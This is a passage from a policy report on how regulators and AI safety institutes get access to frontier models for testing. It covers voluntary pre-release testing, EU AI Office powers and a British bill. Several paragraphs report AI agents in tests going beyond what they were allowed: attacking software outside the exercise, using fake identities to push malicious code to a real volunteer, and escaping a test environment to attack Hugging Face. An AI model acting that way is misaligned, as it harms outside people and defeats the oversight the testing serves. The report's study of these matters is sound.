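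The setting also differs, because employers within five kilometres of each other compete for the same workers, who may read the same newspaper, whereas xAI's nearest equivalent to a neighbour is another AI developer, perhaps in another country. That developer's managers would learn from the Commissioner's report that a company can refuse his main recommendation without paying anything, so publicity about the refusal could encourage others to refuse. Ayres and Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation would predict much the same, since it explains the success of persuasion by the sanctions that back it up.

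### Publicity without fines

The closest test for AI involved auditors with no legal power. In early 2018 Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. It named the suppliers as IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. All three companies' software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

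Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions within about seven months of the audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM, from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft and from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++. Face++, a Chinese company, had the largest drop in percentage points, in response to criticism from foreign researchers who had no power to fine it.

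Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested or named. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31% and Kairos's was 23%, much higher than the named companies' rates. This suggests that naming a company made a difference, but without earlier measurements of Amazon and Kairos, it is unclear whether they were improving too. With only five companies, other explanations are also hard to rule out.

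The audit also had an advantage that the Commissioner lacked with Grok, because software that makes fewer mistakes is a better product and the companies gained commercially by fixing it. A researcher could also measure the problem from outside and measure it again later. The audit included no demand to stop selling the software or collecting faces, so it does not show how the companies would have responded to one.

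Asking companies to be more open has produced less lasting results. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which partly inspired Wang and colleagues' scoring method, rates AI developers on 100 questions about how they build and distribute their models. The average score was 37 in October 2023. The researchers then invited developers to submit their own answers, and by May 2024 the average had risen to 58, largely because companies disclosed information that had not been public. In the December 2025 edition, it fell to 40.

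The fall does not prove that companies became more secretive, because the researchers made some of the questions harder and added companies that disclosed little. A simple explanation for the rise is that the companies that took part had agreed to answer. xAI, new to the index in 2025, tied for the lowest score, 14 out of 100.

Publicity may also work by prompting other people to act. Wang and colleagues describe research by Kogen (2024), who studied a ranking of technology and telecoms companies by how well they respect users' rights. Using internal documents and interviews with people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, Kogen found that the ranking gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information. A regulator's published findings could do the same for journalists and lawyers, or for officials in a country that can issue orders. The effect would then depend on whether any of them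 took up the case, which is hard to predict from the findings.

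## AI safety institutes and access by consent

Unlike Canada's Privacy Commissioner, AI safety institutes cannot demand records. They can examine an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access, so a developer that expects bad findings can prevent them by refusing access at the start.

### Six institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, when Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up their own during 2024.

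| Country | Body | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute (AISI), until February 2025 the AI Safety Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, until June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
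| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | A state-funded electronics research institute |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Federal industry department |

Governments created most AI safety institutes without a statute, so the institutes' researchers have little more authority over a developer than university researchers would. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, does include its institute, but gives the powers to the science ministry. Developers of the largest models must report to the ministry on how they manage risks. The ministry can investigate, order corrections and impose fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

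None of the six institutes can demand access to a model, delay a release or penalize a developer for not responding. No developer is known to have a duty to answer an institute's recommendations. The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot give orders either, but it expects a reply to its recommendations within 90 days and keeps a public record of the responses.

Britain and the United States renamed their institutes, the two oldest, when their governments' priorities changed. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name to emphasise crime and national security over matters such as bias. The US Commerce Department made its renamed centre, CAISI, the industry's main point of contact with the government. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the centre's work with developers as supporting "voluntary product improvements".

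### What a developer can hold back

Access is most useful while the developer can still change the model and its safeguards. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that a later review can still uncover problems, but users will already have the product. A developer can share one model and withhold the next, or send an unfinished version that differs from the one it eventually sells.

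Testers also need a version without the usual protections. Developers use classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests to their models and dangerous answers from them. A tester whose requests are blocked learns little about what the model could do for someone who got past the classifiers. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lets vetted users of Mythos do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology that it blocks in Fable. An institute that could test only Fable would underestimate what the model can do. According to NIST, developers "frequently" give the American centre versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they sometimes don't.

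An institute can learn more if the developer explains how it trained the model and how the safeguards work. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, internal security information and classifier data. It said their findings had led it to change its defences. Without information from the developer, a tester may not be able to tell whether a model fails at a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because the developer trained it to hold back.

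The developer also decides how long the tests can last. The British institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI released it only days later. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, typically needed 42.6 hours to break into the institute's hardest simulated network. A four-day test would not show that a model could break in if it needed five days.

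Finally, a developer can make confidentiality a condition of access, sometimes with good reason, since a full account of how a model broke into a network might help criminals do the same. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and most have apparently not led to a public report. The British institute publishes more, but it also sometimes withholds details. When it reported in 2026 that AI agents had attacked real people's projects during a test, it named Anthropic's Mythos 5 but not the other five models it had tested, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

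### From Bletchley to Gemini 2.5 Pro

At Bletchley, several leading developers agreed in principle that governments could test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet let the British institute do so. Only Google DeepMind, based in London, had allowed something close to it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a separate body in every country and said Meta dealt mainly with the American institute.

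The next month, 16 companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They promised much less on outside testing, saying only that they would consider external evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their home governments, and would tell the public how governments were involved, if at all. A company could therefore refuse every foreign institute without breaking the commitments, as long as it was open about this.

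Access nevertheless improved that year. Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June. In August the American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By the end of the year, the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude and OpenAI's o1. The bad press in April may have helped, but the institutes were also hiring specialists and becoming more useful to the developers.

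In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. About three weeks later it published a short one that did not identify any outside testers. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the British institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. Its reply left open whether the institute got the model before or after the launch.

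Nobody could settle the argument, because the commitments set no deadline for publishing safety information and no one had the job of judging whether a company had kept them. Google DeepMind is based in Britain, so the border was not the obstacle, and a domestic company can ignore a voluntary promise about as easily as a foreign one.

### Who got access in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The British institute received early access, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. It had run the same hacking tests on models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier systems. It found that Mythos could break into poorly defended systems, and it published advice on basic security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After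 Mythos Test*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Anthropic later extended Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to about 200. Canada got access through its cybersecurity agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*). Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia’s cyber defenders* lists Japan and South Korea among the countries reportedly due to get it. Recipients were mainly given access to find weaknesses in their own systems. A cybersecurity agency will learn a lot about a model by using it this way, but judging whether the developer should release it is a different job.

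In June the American government showed that it could cut off this access. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day. The government let selected American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the directive on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Officials from several national institutes, meeting in Seoul, asked for earlier information from Washington before any similar action. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, described their unease to Yoo (2026) in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*.

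The directive used export control law, which binds American companies, and Anthropic complied within a day. The American testing centre has no such power. When the White House wanted OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 later that month, two of its own offices made the request (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). In the same month President Trump had signed an order inviting developers to submit models for testing 30 days before release. The government had reportedly cut the period from 90 days after lobbying, and the order ruled out making the process a "licensing regime" (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). By 10 September the White House had not published its testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

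Anthropic then refused the British institute early access for the first time. It launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first, although American organisations had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to give the model to more partners, including foreign ones.

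The refusal came only weeks after the institute's report on Mythos 5. Agents in that test had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. One agent invented fake identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project, but the volunteer rejected it. Anthropic had a fair reason to be careful and had also paused some outside hacking tests after the incident, so the refusal may not have been punishment for an embarrassing report. The institute had connected the agents to the open internet and switched off some of their filters, which let them reach real people. In July, Anthropic had disclosed three similar incidents in its own tests.

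A request from the American government is a more likely explanation. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who justified the request by saying "they're American companies" and said the policy covered every new frontier model. Two days before Politico's report, the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the British institute reportedly did not get to test (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

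The official's account doesn't entirely fit the record, because the British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only about three weeks earlier. American officials may have finished with that model in time. In October the White House withdrew the request, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The developers could then share models with Britain again, but were not required to.

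| Developer | Institute | Access given or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Britain | Gave early access to Mythos Preview and let it test Mythos 5; withheld Mythos 5.1 and reportedly Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI | Britain | Gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra before release; reportedly withheld GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | United States | Agreements since 2024, renegotiated by May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | United States | New agreements in May 2026 |

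xAI's agreement is interesting because the company refused the Canadian Privacy Commissioner's main recommendation a month later. The two requests were very different, since letting government researchers test a model costs xAI much less than suspending a paid product. The American government can also do far more for xAI, and to it, than Canada can. NIST's announcement does not identify which models xAI has actually supplied, so the agreement shows willingness rather than a record of tests.

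### What OpenAI's consent produced

On 28 September, with GPT-6 Astra already on sale, the British institute published an unfavourable result about the model. OpenAI had let the institute test it before release with the cyber classifiers off. The testers asked the model only to complete a hacking exercise, and this time they simulated everything, so no agent could reach a real target. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model attacked software outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had.

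OpenAI still gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra about six weeks later. The institute tested it on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built over five months with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier networks had contained a deliberate weak point for models to find, but this one had none. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

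AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the result does not describe the product people can buy, because the models were tested with their safeguards off. The simulated network also had no staff defending it, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than intended. Despite these limits, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the same network suggests that the newer models are much more capable.

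This is the best evidence that access by consent can produce frank findings. The December result was less of a test of OpenAI's tolerance than it looks, because the company had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking, its highest risk rating, when it launched the model. The September result put more strain on the relationship, since it showed the model doing something nobody had asked it to do. OpenAI kept cooperating after that, which is a point in favour of the voluntary approach.

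Voluntary testing can also make a developer that cooperates look worse than its untested competitors. The December report covers only OpenAI's models, and the institute expects to test other developers' models later. Until then, OpenAI, which agreed to the test, has a published record of a model breaking into a hardened network. Its competitors have no such record, though their models could be just as dangerous. If journalists and customers read the report as a ranking, refusing to be tested would be the better commercial choice.

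### Testing without permission

An institute can test any product that the public can use by opening an account, trying to get dangerous answers and publishing the results. Such tests are good at showing whether the safeguards work, which is what most users need to know, but they are poor at measuring what the model could do without them, and they come too late to prevent the release. A developer may also forbid such testing in its terms of service and close the testers' accounts, or change the model without telling them. Institutes cannot use this method on models that a company uses only internally.

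When a developer publishes a model's weights, as many Chinese developers do, anyone can download the model and study it. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, and it later evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. When the centre's testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested alongside it.

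The centre was not a neutral judge, because the American government is competing with China over AI and the Commerce Secretary used the DeepSeek results to warn people against relying on foreign models. But other researchers can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat the tests, which they cannot do with the British results on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Testers who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards, as a criminal could, and test it for as long as they like. Developers of closed models rarely offer this access. Testers still learn nothing about the training data unless the developer describes it, and they cannot get the model withdrawn. The American government's review process does not address these limits because, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), it covers only closed models.

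An institute can also announce that a developer has refused it access. Henry de Zoete, the head of the British institute, publicly acknowledged that it had no access to Mythos 5.1, but the Financial Times had already reported this. The Cabinet Office told reporters that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic. An institute has good reason to stay polite about a refusal if it hopes to get access to the developer's next model.

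A refusal is evidence that a developer is careless only if careless developers refuse more often than careful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of developers are careless, and that careless developers refuse 60% of the time and careful ones 10%. Careless developers then account for 12 of every 20 refusals, so a refusal raises the chance that a developer is careless from 20% to 60%. The White House's request weakened this evidence, because when a government asks all its developers to refuse, careful and careless ones behave alike and the chance stays at 20%.

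Advice to other organisations may achieve more than advice to the developer. When the British institute published its December results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences, which they could do whatever OpenAI did. An institute can also pass its findings to a body with legal powers, such as the European Union's AI Office or, in Britain, Ofcom. That body could act only if the laws it enforces covered the danger, and few of those laws were written with a model's hacking ability in mind.

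### Whether institutes should stay voluntary

One argument for leaving institutes without powers is that it helps them recruit, but a government could instead let one agency demand a model and leave the testing to researchers at another. Testing AI models takes people who could earn far more at the companies that build them, and many of these people would rather do research than enforce rules. Geoffrey Irving, who joined the British institute as research director in 2024, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Funding also helps the institute recruit, and Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government AI body in the world.

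Trust is a better argument for access by consent. Anthropic gave the British and American institutes classifier data and early versions of its systems. A company facing fines might have sent these through its lawyers first, or shared only what the law required. Houle and Sossin found that binding powers seem to have made businesses in Canada's provinces only a little less candid, but the commissioners there could compel records and were not asking for companies' most valuable trade secrets.

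Institutes can also change their tests much faster than a legislature can change a law. In April 2026 the British institute reported that a model had completed its simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. By December two models had beaten a simulation of a hardened network. A law that made the April test the standard would have been out of date within months, although a well-drafted law can let the testers choose the tests.

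But access can end suddenly. In September 2026 the British institute reportedly did not get access to four new models from the two developers it had worked with most closely, and regained access only because the White House changed its mind. By then it had built up five months' worth of new testing equipment and could not insist on using it. A legal power might not have helped much, since an American company choosing between a British order and its own government's wishes will probably follow its own government.

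The record for 2026 does not bear out the usual objection to voluntary testing, that the least careful developer is the most likely to refuse. The reasoning behind the objection is sound, because a careless developer has more to lose from an inspection and nothing in a voluntary scheme offsets that. But Anthropic, which got the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety ratings the year before, withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain, while xAI, with one of the lowest scores for openness, signed an agreement with the American centre. Nationality and politics explain those choices better than carelessness does. A country in Canada's position is still vulnerable, because its institute depends on the goodwill of both foreign companies and their government.

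## Giving AI testing bodies legal powers: the European Union and Britain

Since 2 August 2026 the European Union has not needed developers' consent to examine their models. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand information from developers of large AI models, test the models and fine companies that refuse. The British government has asked Parliament for powers, proposed in October 2026, to inspect AI developers and make them test their models, which would make Britain less dependent on their consent. Both sets of powers mostly concern American and Chinese companies, because they build most of the leading models.

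### What the AI Office can demand

The office's powers come from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. They cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and include the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

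The powers resemble Braithwaite's pyramid. The office can first request documents and information by a deadline. If these are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or if the office suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can ask for the source code as well as ordinary access. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments at this stage, which the Commission can make binding. Canada's Privacy Commissioner obtained commitments from OpenAI and Meta, but he cannot fine either company for breaking them.

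Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can be fined just for refusing an information request, and that the rules apply wherever it has its headquarters.

The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of such models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, so the office should hear about many of the largest models before their release. The Act does not require developers to submit each new model for testing before launch. Developers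 have often let the British institute do such testing voluntarily, so it has had more access before launch than the EU office, despite having no legal powers.

A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before offering a general-purpose model there. The representative keeps the technical documents and responds to the AI Office. If it believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and inform the office. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. A developer can ignore this requirement, as DeepSeek did in Italy. Fines fall on the developer, not its representative, so collecting them still depends on the developer's assets in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic both have subsidiaries in Ireland.

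### Declining to sign the code of practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that details how developers can meet their duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

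Neither company disobeyed the law. The code is one way to show compliance, and the Act lets a developer use another if the Commission finds it adequate. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties as one that does, but it lacks a ready-made way to prove that it meets them. The Commission also warned companies outside the code to expect more requests for information.

Meta's refusal is thus less serious than xAI's refusal to suspend its image generator in Canada. Both companies were free to refuse, but Meta was not refusing to stop conduct that a regulator had found unlawful. If the Commission made such a finding against Meta, it could impose the fine itself, whereas Dufresne would have to persuade a judge.

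xAI's choice of chapters fits the earlier Canadian evidence. The copyright chapter it rejected concerns how developers copy material from the web, and the ChatGPT investigation ended with OpenAI conceding almost everything except where its training data comes from.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, confirmed that week that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the recipients (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports more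 than 30 recipients, citing a Commission briefing on 1 September. It adds that the copyright requests went particularly to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published the required summaries of their training data. If so, companies that stayed out of the voluntary process were more likely to receive compulsory requests, as Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend.

The requests followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, although Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act.

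On 14 October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about these incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged them insufficient. The AI Office could make a legal demand within weeks of the incidents, whereas an institute that works by consent could only have asked again.

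Companies' replies are normally confidential, so a late or evasive one may become public only if the Commission acts on it. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether companies gave better answers under compulsion than they had voluntarily. Virkkunen said the requests also covered "external evaluation", so the office might learn what outside testers found, including those the developer invited. A developer that expects this may become more careful about what it lets anyone test or write down. Stoddart and Scassa raised the same worry about candour in the case of privacy regulators.

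### What a recall would not prevent

On 11 September, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told providers to "get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he also said models could be restricted, withdrawn or recalled "in extreme cases". This threat matters more than a fine to a developer that earns a lot in Europe, because a model taken off the market earns nothing there while the developer argues its case.

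But this power is poorly suited to the incidents that prompted the remark. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers them, according to Bot Mutiny, probably because its duties apply to models placed on the European market, while the agents were running in the companies' own tests. If the Commission had recalled the model behind the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had to stop selling it to Europeans. But it could have continued the test in the United States, and an agent there can reach a European server as easily as an American one. Clearview's departure from Canada left a similar gap.

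Recalls suit harms that happen through the product itself, such as sexualised deepfakes made by European users. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has gone further and banned AI systems that generate explicit images of people without their consent. That could matter to xAI, because in January X limited its block on undressing real people to places where such pictures were illegal. The ban may have come slightly too early for the officials who have to enforce it, because the Commission's procedural rules for cases about AI systems were still in draft in November. That month the Future of Life Institute asked for stronger protection for outsiders who give the Commission information, in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*.

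### The British clause

The British government has chosen to legislate for these powers through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, although the bill is mainly about essential services, such as energy, health and drinking water, and the digital companies they depend on. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes the bill's central duty, which is to report a significant cyber incident within 24 hours and give a fuller account within 72.

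In September, ministers were already exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government wanted the bill to cover "AI cyber and loss of control risks", meaning cyber attacks that use AI and AI systems that act beyond their instructions. He gave the reporting of near misses as an example in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). The government tabled its amendment on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

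Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article for the news site UnHerd, describes a clause in the bill that would let the government inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their own models, with sanctions for those that don't comply. It would apply to companies anywhere in the world through their customers in Britain. The bill lets regulators designate a company as a "critical supplier" if its failure could disrupt an essential service. If an electricity company relies on an AI model, Smith explains, both the model and its developer could fall under the bill.

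Smith adds that this could happen even if the electricity company had built its system on a model whose weights the developer had published. The developer might then have no contract with the electricity company and no income from Britain, and might not know that anyone there was using its model. Britain would have authority over the developer but nothing to withhold from it. On the leverage view, such a developer would probably ignore an inspection demand, as 4chan ignored Ofcom.

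The British customer, however, cannot ignore its regulator. The government also plans to make essential services manage the risks from their suppliers, for instance through contract terms, security checks and plans for replacing a supplier. A regulator could therefore require the electricity company to use only models whose developers allow testing, without having to issue an order abroad. Developers that sell to British infrastructure would have a commercial reason to agree. This is probably the most enforceable part of the British approach, though it protects only the services that the bill covers and would not apply to a dangerous model that none of them use.

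| | EU AI Office | British clause |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a foreign developer into scope | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU | Supplying a model that an essential or digital service relies on |
| Demand information | Yes | Inspection |
| Test the model | Yes, usually after an information request falls short | Yes, and the government could require the developer to test it |
| Take a model off the market | Yes | Ministers were exploring restrictions in September; MPs still listed this power as missing in November |
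| Penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Sanctions |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 2 August | Not yet law |

The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take it up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. Even if the clause becomes law in its October form, developers will not face detailed duties straight away, because the government plans to set them out in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

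### Too broad, or too narrow

Smith's main complaint is that the clause would get too little scrutiny. The government added it at the last stage at which either house could make substantial amendments, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to debate the British state's first general power over AI developers. She also objects that the clause gives ministers too much discretion.

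Narayan had given a partial answer in advance, saying the government would consider proposals with members of Parliament, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. That consultation partly meets the objection, but Parliament can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation, not amend it, so members would be unable to narrow a rule they mostly liked. Ministers also present the clause as a way to learn how AI incidents happen and prevent repeats, a much more modest aim than the powers Smith describes would allow. A future government could still use those powers in full, whatever today's ministers intend.

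Other critics think the bill does too little. A House of Lords committee concluded that it does not meet the security standards the country needs and urged ministers to widen its scope (Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Two days later, on 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the rules for AI, including the lack of statutory access to models and of a power to stop their release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or action when the AI Security Institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee published the report a month after the government tabled its clause, which suggests that the committee did not think the clause solved the problem.

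These criticisms are compatible, because a clause can give ministers wide discretion over the developers it covers and still omit the power to halt a release, which would matter most if a test went badly.

### Whether powers cost access

The most serious objection is that developers will respond to compulsion by withholding their models. Smith points out that Britain has no developer of its own making leading general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese ones, partly to find and repair weaknesses in its software. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

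"Access" here means both whether British customers can buy a model as soon as Americans can and whether British testers can examine it before it goes on sale. Legal powers could improve one and worsen the other. For example, a developer might let the institute test every model but launch in Britain a month late.

Smith supports the objection with a study of the first kind of access by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The study found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Smith attributes this to "regulatory friction". If the EU's stricter AI rules caused the whole difference between Britain and the EU, copying them would lead developers to delay or withhold about four more releases in every 100 in Britain.

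Compulsory testing cannot have caused the British 7%, because Britain had no power to require it. Other laws, such as those on data protection or online safety, may explain some of the delays, as may commercial decisions about where to launch first. The EU figure is also little evidence of the effect of the AI Office's powers, which had been in force for less than three months when Smith cited it, although developers had been preparing for the Act for much longer. Percentages of releases also give a minor model the same weight as a flagship and don't show how long customers waited.

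In July 2024, before the AI Act's duties began, Meta announced that it would not release its next image-capable models in the EU because regulators there were too unpredictable. Its difficulty was with data protection law and training on Europeans' posts, yet it planned to release the models in Britain, where data protection law was almost identical. Meta was apparently reacting more to how regulators applied the law than to the law's wording, so it is hard to blame the decision on one law. A British testing power might therefore cause little delay if officials used it predictably.

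The evidence on testers' access is thinner and mostly points the other way. Britain's institute had no legal powers when it lost early access to several models in September 2026, probably because of the White House's request. After the government tabled its clause on 19 October, OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before release, from 10 November. This is weak evidence that developers will keep cooperating once the clause takes effect, because only three weeks had passed and the clause was not yet law. It does suggest that they do not withdraw as soon as legislation is proposed.

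A legal duty might even have given a willing developer an excuse to refuse that request, since it could have told American officials that it had no choice. A British duty would have achieved very little against a binding order like the export control directive of June 2026, because no developer can obey both governments when one forbids what the other requires.

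## International bodies without power over companies

When Britain and the United States make opposite demands of the same developer, an international body is unlikely to settle the matter, because most such bodies have even less hold over companies than national regulators do. They address their advice to states and cannot make a state follow it. The advice reaches a developer only if a government turns it into a law or a contract term, and that government then has to enforce it, often across a border.

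Addressing many states at once raises the chance that at least one will get the developer to comply. Suppose a body recommends that outsiders test every large model before release. To use invented numbers, each government has a 30% chance of acting on this, and the developer has a 50% chance of complying with any government that does. A single government then succeeds 15% of the time, but if ten governments decide independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80%. One success might be enough, because a test done in one country is useful everywhere. However, real governments don't decide independently, since many of them watch what Washington does first.

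A few bodies can bind states. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that every member state must carry out, but the United States and China, home to most leading AI developers, can each veto those sanctions. The European Union can also bind companies directly, because its members gave it the power to make law.

### What exists for AI

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it produces | Monitoring |
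|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | A yearly report and shorter briefs | None of companies |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN member states, with companies, researchers and campaigners | A yearly meeting of up to two days, and a summary | None |
| Reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code | Organisations that choose to report | Their own reports, published in full | The OECD checks that reports are complete |
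| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Joint tests and guidance for testers | None of companies as a network |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 20 states and the EU have signed | Legal duties for states, once in force | Reports by states to a conference of the parties |

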